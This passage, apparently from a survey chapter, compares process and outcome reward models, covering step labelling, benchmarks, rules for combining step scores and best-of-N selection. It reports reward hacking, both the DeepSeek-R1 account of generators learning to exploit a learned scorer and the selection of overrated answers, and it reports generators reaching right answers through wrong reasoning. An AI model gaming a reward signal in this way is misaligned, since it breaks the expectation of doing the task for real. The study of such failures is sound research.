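A proof checker can label steps without relying on opinion, but each step must first be translated into formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels a step as correct if its translation passes Lean. In one of its examples, a mathematically sound step is labeled incorrect because the translation calls a library theorem in a form that the installed version does not accept. Lean also requires every step to be justified, while the human labels in *ProcessBench*, the benchmark of first errors from the previous section, count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains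 most of its verifier's shortfall on *ProcessBench*, but does not test this directly.

### A direct comparison of labels

Besides the rollout and human labels compared in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from a judge. Two of the training sets contained the same 860,000 samples and differed only in whether the labels came from eight rollouts per step or from a 72-billion-parameter judge. In the table, the first four score columns cover the parts of *ProcessBench*, and the last gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model picks one of eight solutions.

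| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (their own) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

Their own rollout labels gave the best error detection on easy school problems, but did far worse than the judge's on olympiad problems because the model trained on them rejected many correct solutions. It accepted only 41.3% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 97.1%. False zeros would have this effect, since a completer often fails on a hard problem even when the steps so far are correct. Noisy labels can also make a model too lenient. The model trained on Math-Shepherd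 accepted 93.8% of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

To fix this, they keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples. The model trained on the rest did much better on *ProcessBench* than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The two methods tend to make different mistakes, since the completer recovering from an error doesn't affect whether the judge notices it, or vice versa. The filter cannot catch mistakes they share, and it probably discards many difficult solutions, because the two are likely to disagree on those.

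Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering, both for finding errors and for selecting solutions. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving a sound step a soft label below 1 makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. They also found that results worsened as they required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before counting a step as correct.

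### How best-of-N can mislead

Models trained on the four training sets score nearly the same in the last column of the table, from 64.3% to 65.9%, but the top-scoring model is much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels. All four score below a plain majority vote, which gets 66.2%, while a perfect selector would get 74.7%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to best-of-N grading, which considers only the final answer. On hard problems, as the previous section described, generators often reach the right answer through wrong steps. A reward model that correctly gives such a solution a low score can lose credit if the program then returns another solution with a wrong answer. A reward model that scores the flawed solution highly enough for the program to return it gets credit for a right answer.

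Developers who tune their models to this measure may therefore end up with something close to an outcome reward model. In several public process reward models, including one trained on Math-Shepherd, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Rankings from these models that use the lowest step score or the product of all step scores depend heavily on the final answer.

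Best-of-N is a poor test of whether the scores for intermediate steps are right, which matters for a search that relies on those scores to prune unfinished solutions. It can still be a useful test for someone who wants only correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues used the filtered labels to train two public models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The smaller one averaged 73.5 on *ProcessBench* and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, ahead of the majority vote. The larger one reached 78.3 and 69.3%.

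### Scorers that write out a check

The models described so far read a solution and return only scores. Another design has the model write an analysis of each step before it gives a verdict. The probability the model assigns to the word "correct" in the verdict can then be used as a score.

An ordinary reasoning model can check a solution step by step when prompted, but not reliably. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words of the prompt could move the *ProcessBench* score by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

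Khalifa and colleagues' model, ThinkPRM, corrects this with a small amount of training. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write many checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if it had the right format, was not too long and agreed with the human label on every step. Training their largest model on 1,000 such checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, took 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. On *ProcessBench*, ThinkPRM beat conventional scorers trained on about 100 times as many labels by up to 8 points. So few labels are enough because the starting model can already reason about mathematics. They also suggest that rollout labels could replace the human ones in the filter, though this would reintroduce the errors in rollout labels.

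ThinkPRM takes more compute in use than a conventional scorer, which processes a solution once and gives all its step scores together. ThinkPRM's checks are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. If a beam search compares 16 candidates at each of ten steps, and each check takes 3,000 tokens, the checks add up to 480,000 tokens. The generator writes only 16,000 tokens if each candidate step is 100 tokens long. In best-of-16, with one check for each finished solution, the checks would take 48,000 tokens.

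GenPRM, a similar model from 2025, also writes an analysis of each step. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collected results in which the 7-billion-parameter version of GenPRM scores 74.3 on *ProcessBench*, less than a point above the 73.5 of the conventional model of the same size trained on filtered labels. On this test, then, written checks have mainly reduced the number of labels needed and have not greatly improved accuracy.

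### Tying step scores to the final outcome

The cross-entropy loss treats each prefix separately, so a model can give one prefix 0.1 and the next 0.9 without any penalty for the jump itself. The loss also cannot use solutions that have only a final-answer label, although these labels are far cheaper to collect than step labels.

Conditional reward modelling connects the scores through the first error. The model estimates, for each step, the probability αₜ that this step introduces an error given that there was none before. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still sound after t steps is

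(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

This product at the last step can be compared with the final result, so a final-answer label affects the estimates for all earlier steps. But the product cannot rise from one step to the next, so a solution's score stays low after a mistake, even if a later step corrects it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* adds a way back. For each step the model estimates a break probability αₜ, that a sound solution becomes unsound, and a repair probability βₜ, that the step fixes or replaces an earlier error. If Gₜ is the probability that the solution is sound after step t, with G₀ = 1, then

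Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ × (1 − αₜ) + (1 − Gₜ₋₁) × βₜ

Take a solution in which the second step contains a likely error and the third corrects it.

| Step | Break probability | Repair probability | Score with repair | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

The training loss is the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one comparing Gₜ with the step label wherever a step has one, and the other comparing the last G with the final-answer label. The researchers used only a fifth of PRM800K and mixed in three solutions with final-answer labels for each one with step labels. The step labels are still needed to keep the intermediate scores meaningful, because a final answer alone does not show which step went wrong. PRM800K contains little evidence about repairing errors, because its labels stop at the first error.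 The model must learn much of this from final-answer labels, but a correct answer can also come from luck. To reduce this problem, the researchers used final-answer labels from which a language-model judge had removed doubtful cases.

In beam search, the method did 5.6% better on average than the public model trained on filtered labels. The new loss may not account for the whole gain, because the method starts from Qwen3-4B and the public model starts from the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

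GPRM brings in the outcome differently, by showing the reward model what happens after the step. The input contains the question, the earlier steps with the model's own verdicts on them, the current step and the rest of the solution. The model then checks in writing whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it properly, whether it is valid in itself and whether it helps answer the question. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that a step can look like a mistake when it is the start of a useful detour. In their tests with the 4-billion-parameter version, removing the later steps lowered the *ProcessBench* score from 72.3 to 56.3, and removing the earlier verdicts lowered it to 61.1.

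Finished solutions already contain the later steps, so showing them to GPRM takes little extra computation. In best-of-8 selection, showing these steps raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 47.8% to 50.0% and used 16% more tokens. In a step-by-step search, the generator must complete each candidate to produce the later steps before GPRM can use them in scoring. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator and eight candidates per step, these continuations raised GPRM-4B's accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0% and used 72% more tokens.

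Part of this gain may not come from better judgment of the step. Completing a candidate amounts to running one rollout, which gives the scorer the resulting answer, much as in lookahead search. The comparison also holds the number of candidates fixed, not the token budget. With the same number of tokens, the search without continuations could have considered roughly 14 candidates per step instead of eight, but Zhang, Jiao and colleagues do not report results for that setting.

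### Tests of error detection in 2026

PRMBench, a newer benchmark than *ProcessBench*, tests for several types of error, grouped into simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model inserted the errors into correct solutions, and people verified the results. *ProcessBench* instead uses errors that models made on their own while generating solutions.

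Models rank differently on the two tests. In the tables of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM scores 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, prompted as a judge, scores higher on ProcessBench (87.9) but lower on PRMBench (68.8). GPRM was trained partly on solutions with planted errors, which may help it on PRMBench. Its ProcessBench score is also below the 78.3 that the 72-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues reached in January 2025. The commercial models in these tables all date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 find errors.

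In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) take step labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, a language model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A step's label is high when the router concentrates its probability on the sub-networks it selects and does so steadily throughout the step. This requires no people, judges or rollouts. They tested the resulting reward model by having generators rewrite their solutions from the lowest-scoring step onwards. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with the better of two other automatically trained models.

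The evidence that these labels reflect errors is weaker. Deng and colleagues compared the router's behaviour with the scores of other process reward models, not with human labels, and the correlations were never above 0.37. They also rescale the labels within each solution, so a high label means only that a step looks better than the other steps in that solution. That is enough to choose which step to rewrite, but not enough for beam search, which has to compare prefixes from different solutions.

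## Outcome rewards compared with process rewards

To rank finished solutions with a process reward model (PRM), a program has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. The rule for combining them can change which solution ranks first, so comparisons of outcome reward models (ORMs) with PRMs also depend on it.

### From a list of step scores to one score

The program can take the last score, the lowest, the mean, the product, the sum or the highest. The table applies these rules to four invented solutions.

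| Rule | A: six steps at 0.9 | B: two steps at 0.8 | C: 0.9, then 0.3, then 0.95 | D: three steps at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 5.40 | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Only the product ranks B above A, although every step of A scores higher than every step of B. The product penalises length: at 0.95 per step, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.36. This penalty is reasonable if each score is the true probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, because a longer solution has more steps that could be wrong, but it is unfair if the model is underconfident and gives sound steps 0.95.

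Solution C contains a doubtful step and then seems to recover. The lowest score and the product both count that step heavily and prefer D, while the other four rules prefer C. The sum rewards length, so twelve mediocre steps at 0.5 each would total 6 and beat A. The highest score ignores every step except the best one, so a solution with one obviously true step can score well despite any number of errors.

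In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared all six rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They generated eight solutions per question with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scored them with the public 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels.

| Way of choosing among eight solutions | Mean accuracy |
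|---|---|
| Last score | 72.7% |
| Lowest score | 72.2% |
| Mean | 72.1% |
| Product | 72.0% |
| Majority vote, no PRM | 71.4% |
| Highest score | 68.8% |
| Sum | 67.6% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 79.8% |

The differences between the top four rules are not statistically significant. The sum and highest-score rules do worse than a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The best rule gains 1.3 points over the vote, out of a possible 8.4 with perfect selection. The choice of rule hardly matters on easy problems such as those in GSM8K, where the top four all score 96.4%. On OlympiadBench, they range from 46.1% for the lowest-score rule to 48.4% for the last-score rule.

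Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the source of the training labels. The results of Cinquin and colleagues come from one PRM and show only small gaps between rules, so they neither confirm nor refute this. The lowest score also had the strongest correlation with correctness, although the last score picked slightly better solutions. A correlation over all solutions partly reflects how well a score separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among eight answers to the same question.

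A PRM read only at its last step works much like an ORM. In both cases a network reads the whole solution and returns one number, and the earlier scores have no effect on the ranking. If the PRM estimates value, its target at the last step is also the same as the ORM's. The remaining difference is that the PRM was trained with a label on every step and the ORM with one label per solution. An ORM can also supply step scores, as the value model of Yu and colleagues does. The names ORM and PRM therefore conflate two separate questions, whether step labels produce a better scorer and whether step scores are useful to the program that has them.

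### The early comparisons on mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback using a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain a step that human annotators marked wrong.

The researchers trained their outcome reward model (ORM) on 96 sampled solutions per problem, which a program labelled by final answer. For the process reward model (PRM), annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights, so the PRM was also shaped by the outcome labels. They used each model to choose among 96 solutions by a score-weighted vote.

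| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models clearly outperform the vote. The PRM has a small lead over the ORM, but its lead in trace error is well within the uncertainty. Two annotators checked many of the solutions and often disagreed. The ORM's trace error is 0.6% if only mistakes that both annotators marked count, and 8.3% if a mark from either is enough. For the PRM, the range is 0.5% to 6.5%.

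A right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The generator correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer, 12. This generator had been trained only on final answers, starting from a few worked examples. With majority voting, its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for a generator trained to imitate human solutions, although their final-answer errors were nearly the same (23.5% and 22.3%).

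Although the ORM was trained to predict whether the final answer was right, its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Some of this gap is unavoidable. After a correct first step, no scorer can know that the solution will later go wrong, so a high score will agree with the step label and disagree with the outcome label. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at the last step. They suggest that the network finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They also warn that the result may hold only for problems where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. This is true of GSM8K, but flawed solutions to olympiad problems often reach the right answer.

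A year later, Lightman and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in favor of process rewards, using harder problems and far more human labels. They trained a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) from GPT-4, then used each to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

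The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, though. The PRM's came from PRM800K, for which the researchers had deliberately picked convincing wrong solutions to label. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large, but they had sampled it without this selection. To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues simulated the labelling with a large PRM. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: one per step from the large PRM, one per solution from the large PRM, and one per solution based on the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM gave better results than final-answer labels, which also mark solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by luck.

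This experiment is the best evidence that step labels by themselves improve a scorer. A single label of 0 on a twelve-step solution doesn't show which step was wrong, so the network needs many examples to learn to locate the error, whereas a step label marks its position directly. The experiment depends on a good source of labels, here a large PRM trained on about 800,000 human labels.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

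In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, with rewards that came mostly from programs checking final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A line of algebra is a natural unit, but a long passage of exploration has no obvious divisions.
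- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the generator learns to produce text that scores well without being better. Retraining the reward model to counter this takes more resources and complicates the training.

These remarks concern training, but many later discussions apply them to search too. According to the same passage, a PRM can be good at re-ranking a set of answers or assisting a guided search, but its benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation.

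The difficulties of dividing text into steps and labelling them also apply to search, since a PRM must be trained before a search can use it. Reward hacking is milder in search because the generator cannot learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, but choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can still select one that the scorer has overrated.

### Four kinds of verifier in fourteen subjects

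Nearly all the evidence so far comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the findings hold in other domains. They compared two types of both ORMs and PRMs, those that return only scores and those that first write out a check of the solution. The times in the table are for solutions by an 8-billion-parameter generator.

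| Verifier | How it arrives at a score | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only ORM | Reads the solution and returns one number | 0.0005 |
| Score-only PRM | Returns a number for each step, of which the lowest counts | 0.0005 |
| Check-writing ORM | Writes an analysis, then answers yes or no to whether the answer is correct | 0.0571 |
| Check-writing PRM | Writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error, then answers yes or no for the whole solution | 0.0306 |

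A check-writing model's score is the probability it assigns to "yes", averaged over 10 to 16 separately sampled checks. The check-writing ORM takes over a hundred times as long as either score-only model.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether the usual results would hold in mathematics under equal conditions. They trained all four verifiers on the human labels of PRM800K, using the same starting models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the ORMs, they combined each solution's step labels into a single label, which was 1 only if every step was correct. The verifiers then picked the best of 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found, and the smaller score-only ORM did worse than a majority vote. The check-writing models did better than the score-only ones, and the check-writing ORM slightly outperformed the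 check-writing PRM.

The broader test used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. The questions cover 14 categories, including law, psychology, chemistry, history, philosophy and engineering. The training data were about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. These subjects had no human step labels available, so a 70-billion-parameter language model marked the first bad step in each solution. Five generators, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, produced the solutions for the test.

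The ranking changed, and the check-writing ORM was now the best overall, with gains in every subject. The score-only ORM did about as well as the score-only PRM, while the check-writing PRM fell behind. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they built the verifiers from two other models. The check-writing ORM also led on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that none of the verifiers had trained on. On medical and legal exam questions, both check-writing models clearly beat the score-only ones, and the check-writing ORM beat the check-writing PRM on one generator's solutions and matched it on another's.

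### Why step scoring suffered on long solutions

The first of Lee and colleagues' two explanations is that a PRM has more chances to be wrong about a longer solution. If it wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 14% of sound five-step solutions and in 60% of sound thirty-step ones. When a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, one such mistake is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

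Long solutions also contain more corrections, which a PRM does not learn to recognise if its training labels stop at the first wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer. The PRMs were especially poor at predicting that these answers were right. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs on these solutions but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly to treat everything after a mistake as wrong. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply when the researchers kept the last step but replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs were not simply recognising familiar answers.

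They also prove a theorem in which a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays below a constant. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes that the spread of an ORM's errors has a limit that does not depend on length, which is most of what the theorem should establish. The proof also assumes that a correct ending implies correct steps throughout, which the 15.3% contradict. Finally, it multiplies the step scores, while the experiments use the lowest one.

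Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, from one or two steps up to more than thirteen, and found that the PRMs' ability to predict right answers fell considerably more with length than the ORMs' did. Across the 14 subjects, they also correlated the average number of steps with the verifier's gain over a majority vote. The correlation was −0.61 for the check-writing PRM, −0.06 for the score-only PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the two ORMs. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to pass the usual test of significance, and only the check-writing PRM's does. The results therefore don't establish that length affects answer selection for the score-only PRM.

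The second explanation concerns the training data. A test with deliberately flipped labels confirmed that errors in machine-made step labels hurt the score-only PRM in particular. The check-writing PRM was robust to flipped labels but was harmed by how the researchers filtered its data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. If a judge agrees with each label 90% of the time, 66% of four-step checks survive this filter, but only 12% of twenty-step checks do. A check for the ORM needs to match just one label, whatever its length. The filter left about 94,000 checks for the PRM and 172,000 for the ORM, and the PRM's checks were much shorter than the solutions it later had to judge. The PRM gained least in the subjects where this mismatch in length was largest.

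This suggests that the check-writing PRM performed poorly partly because of how its training data was made, so its results may be weak evidence about step-by-step checking in general. Lee and colleagues tried to repair the data with a looser filter and with new labels from a stronger model. More checks survived, but the length mismatch hardly shrank and the results did not improve, so the cause remains uncertain.

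Lee and colleagues note that the study covers only tasks whose answers a program can check. The verifiers also ranked only finished solutions. The results therefore apply to best-of-N, where step scores are least useful, and don't show whether outcome or process reward models would be better at guiding unfinished solutions.

### Legal questions

*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) compares three methods on five multiple-choice legal tests: majority vote, best-of-N, and a guided tree search that splits its budget among separate subtrees and follows the highest-scoring steps in each. The generators were Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and each method had a budget of up to 16 solutions.

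In the main comparison, best-of-N with a general ORM and tree search with a multi-subject PRM each improved on majority voting by about 1.4% with the smallest generator, but not at all with the larger ones. Larger verifiers did somewhat better. A 70-billion-parameter ORM that the researchers had trained partly on legal data improved on majority voting by 4.5% with the smallest generator and by 1.2% with the largest.

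The exception was a version of a law exam with 32 options per question. With the largest generator, best-of-N improved on the vote by 10.2% and tree search by 12.4%. These gains are relative. Accuracy on this exam was about 20% in the researchers' tuning runs, so 12.4% amounts to roughly two percentage points. Verifiers may help more on such an exam because the generator is usually wrong, which makes its most common answer a poor choice. On a yes-or-no test with the same generator, both methods did slightly worse than the vote.

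In their legal study, Romano and colleagues found that PRMs beat ORMs of similar size, both at choosing finished solutions and at guiding the search. In the 14-subject study, however, Lee and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well. The PRMs' advantage in the legal study may owe more to training data than to step labels, because that study compared existing models trained on different data. Its 8-billion-parameter PRM, VersaPRM, was trained on solutions to exam questions in many subjects, including law. The ORMs of that size were trained on general data, with legal material added in one case. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same dataset, which they adapted from VersaPRM's.

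### Agents that use tools

For an agent, a step is an action such as calling a program or a database. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 test cases for scorers of such steps. Each case includes the history of a task, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, and the scorer has to choose between the two actions. In one case, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. Both actions reflect an understanding of the request, but the wrong one calls the copy tool with full file paths, which the tool does not accept. The correct action first changes to the right directory.

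Guessing would be right half the time, and existing PRMs scored close to that. Three trained for mathematics scored between 50.8% and 52.8%, and one trained for web browsing scored 49.2%. General language models acting as judges did much better, with 74.4% for GPT-5 and 75.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter PRM on tool use, and it scored 78.6%.

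That last figure should be read with caution because the researchers trained their PRM on part of the data from two of the benchmark's four sources. On the other two sources it scored 84.7% and 73.3%, below the best general models, which scored over 90% on both. Its lead comes mostly from one of the sources it was trained on, where it scored 86.4% and the general models scored 41% to 46%. It is odd that these models did worse than guessing there, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also two of the three judges that checked the benchmark's labels.

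Li and colleagues also used several scorers to pick the best of eight candidates on two of the underlying benchmarks. A scorer's accuracy in the paired test predicted the gain well, and scorers with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse than it was without them. These results show that we cannot assume a PRM trained on algebra can judge anything else, but they do not show that agents need process rewards, because the study did not test an ORM.

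### Does step scoring allow early pruning?

If a search can drop a hopeless solution after three of its ten steps, it avoids generating the other seven. This pruning requires scores for partial solutions, which an ORM trained only to score finished solutions cannot provide. However, a model can learn to score partial solutions without step labels. In the legal study, the 70-billion-parameter ORM, trained without step labels, guided the tree search better than the 8-billion-parameter VersaPRM, probably because its size made up for the lack of those labels.

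Early step scores may not be accurate enough to guide a search. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, selecting after every step gave a final-answer error one to two points higher than selecting among whole solutions. Cinquin and colleagues measured how well each step's score predicts a correct final answer, and found a correlation of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even perfect scores would be less predictive at early steps, because the outcome is not yet settled. But a search still has to make its first and most far-reaching cuts using the least predictive scores. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, guided search used more compute than best-of-8 without a significant gain.

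Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, found that their beam search beat best-of-N with an ORM. They changed the scorer and the search method at the same time, and their scores estimated value and progress, whereas Cinquin's PRM had learned from correctness labels. Early pruning can therefore help, but using a PRM does not guarantee that it will.

### Does it locate errors?

The clearest advantage of process rewards is that they can show where a solution goes wrong. A single score for the whole solution does not. Someone correcting a proof needs to know where the error is, as does a program that has the generator rewrite a solution from its first bad step. Outcome reward models (ORMs) can locate the error only indirectly, by scoring successive prefixes of the solution and finding where the score drops.

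The quality of the step labels matters most here, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of labels showed. The tool-use results also support this, since mathematics PRMs could not distinguish right actions from wrong ones. Locating errors is of little use to a program that only has to return an answer, because it will discard the information about where the other solutions failed.

### Does it ensure sound reasoning?

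A PRM trained on step correctness should reject a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, while an ORM trained on final answers learns to accept it. On GSM8K this made little difference. Selecting solutions with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, and selecting with the PRM cut it to 3.5%. The gap should be wider on hard problems, but none of these studies used human annotators to measure it on them.

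The 14-subject study counts the same behaviour as a fault because it grades only the final answer. That is fair for someone who only wants the answer, but for a teacher who will show the solution to a student, the PRM has worked as intended. Part of the disagreement between studies comes from this choice of measure.

A reward model can be trained to judge whether a solution is sound without scoring each step. Lightman and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues in their mathematics experiment, trained outcome reward models (ORMs) on one label per solution, positive only if the whole solution was sound. Producing those labels still required checking the steps, but the resulting model returns one number.

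### Where each kind has won

The table lists the comparisons of ORMs and PRMs as selectors of finished solutions.

| Comparison | Source of the step labels | Did both kinds learn from the same solutions? | Better selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | People, 1,560 solutions | No | PRM, by 0.7 points |
| Lightman and colleagues, MATH | People, 75,000 solutions | No | PRM, by 5.8 points |
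| Lightman and colleagues, smaller models | A large PRM | Yes | PRM |
| Lee and colleagues, mathematics | People | Yes | PRM if score-only, ORM by a little if check-writing |
| Lee and colleagues, 14 subjects | A language model | Yes | Level if score-only, ORM if check-writing |
| Romano and colleagues, law | A language model | No | PRM at similar size |

Among models that output only a score and were trained on the same solutions, process reward models (PRMs) have outperformed outcome reward models (ORMs) on mathematics, with labels that came directly or indirectly from people. On mixed subjects, with labels from a language model, the two have performed about equally well. ORMs have done better when both kinds of model write out a check of the solution before judging it. A model that reasons through the whole solution is already examining the steps, so labeling each one adds less.

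Lee and colleagues recommend a PRM that outputs only scores when solutions are short, labels are clean and time is limited. For long solutions or mixed subjects, they recommend an ORM that writes out its checks, if enough computation is available. When step labels are noisy, they recommend an ORM of either type. This advice fits their results on selecting among finished solutions.

The studies that moved from mathematics to other subjects also switched from human to machine labels, and usually to longer solutions. No study here trained both kinds of model on human step labels outside mathematics. It is therefore unclear whether process rewards lose their advantage in law or medicine because of the subject or because lawyers and doctors have not labeled the steps.

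## Why choosing the highest score favours overrated answers

A candidate can get the highest score from an outcome or process reward model because it is good or because the model overrates it. A program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to select a solution that is worse than its score suggests. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

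### A score as quality plus error

Split the score of candidate i into three parts:

sᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here qᵢ is the candidate's true quality. The bias bᵢ is an error the reward model makes consistently on candidates of that kind, such as extra credit for long solutions. The noise eᵢ is zero on average and would differ if developers retrained the model from another random starting point.

Suppose eight candidates are equally good and their scores have unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program picks the candidate with the largest error, so its score overstates its quality by 1.42 on average, even though it is no better than the other seven. With 100 candidates, the average overstatement grows to 2.51.

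Selection does help when quality varies. If quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions, then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

μ + (s − μ) × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

where μ is the average quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of a candidate's lead over the average is real and half is luck.

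### One good candidate among bad ones

Now suppose one candidate is good, with quality 2, and the rest are bad, with quality 0. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the noise in a single score. The errors are normal and independent, with no bias.

If the good candidate scores x, each bad one scores lower with probability Φ(x), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. All m rivals score lower with probability Φ(x)ᵐ. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the probability that the good candidate ranks first:

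P(m) = ∫ φ(x − 2) Φ(x)ᵐ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x.

| Bad rivals | Good candidate ranks first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 7 | 71% |

A rival outscores the good candidate if its error exceeds the good candidate's by more than 2, which happens 8% of the time. With seven rivals, the good candidate would come first only 56% of the time (0.92⁷) if these comparisons were independent. The true figure is higher because all seven rivals are compared with the same score, and when that score is high, it exceeds most of theirs at once.

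The percentages fall because the table adds only bad candidates, whereas real sampling also adds good ones. A good candidate ranks first 82% of the time when there is one among four, and 89% of the time when there are two among eight. In this example, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality, so a larger N helps even though every score is noisy.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

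Accuracy can fall only if some wrong answers outscore the right ones at the top of the score range. Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions are correct, 69% are wrong and score below every correct one, and 1% are wrong but score above every correct one. Best-of-N then succeeds when the sample contains at least one correct solution and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ.

| N | Coverage | Chance of an overrated wrong answer | Accuracy |
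|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 4% | 73% |
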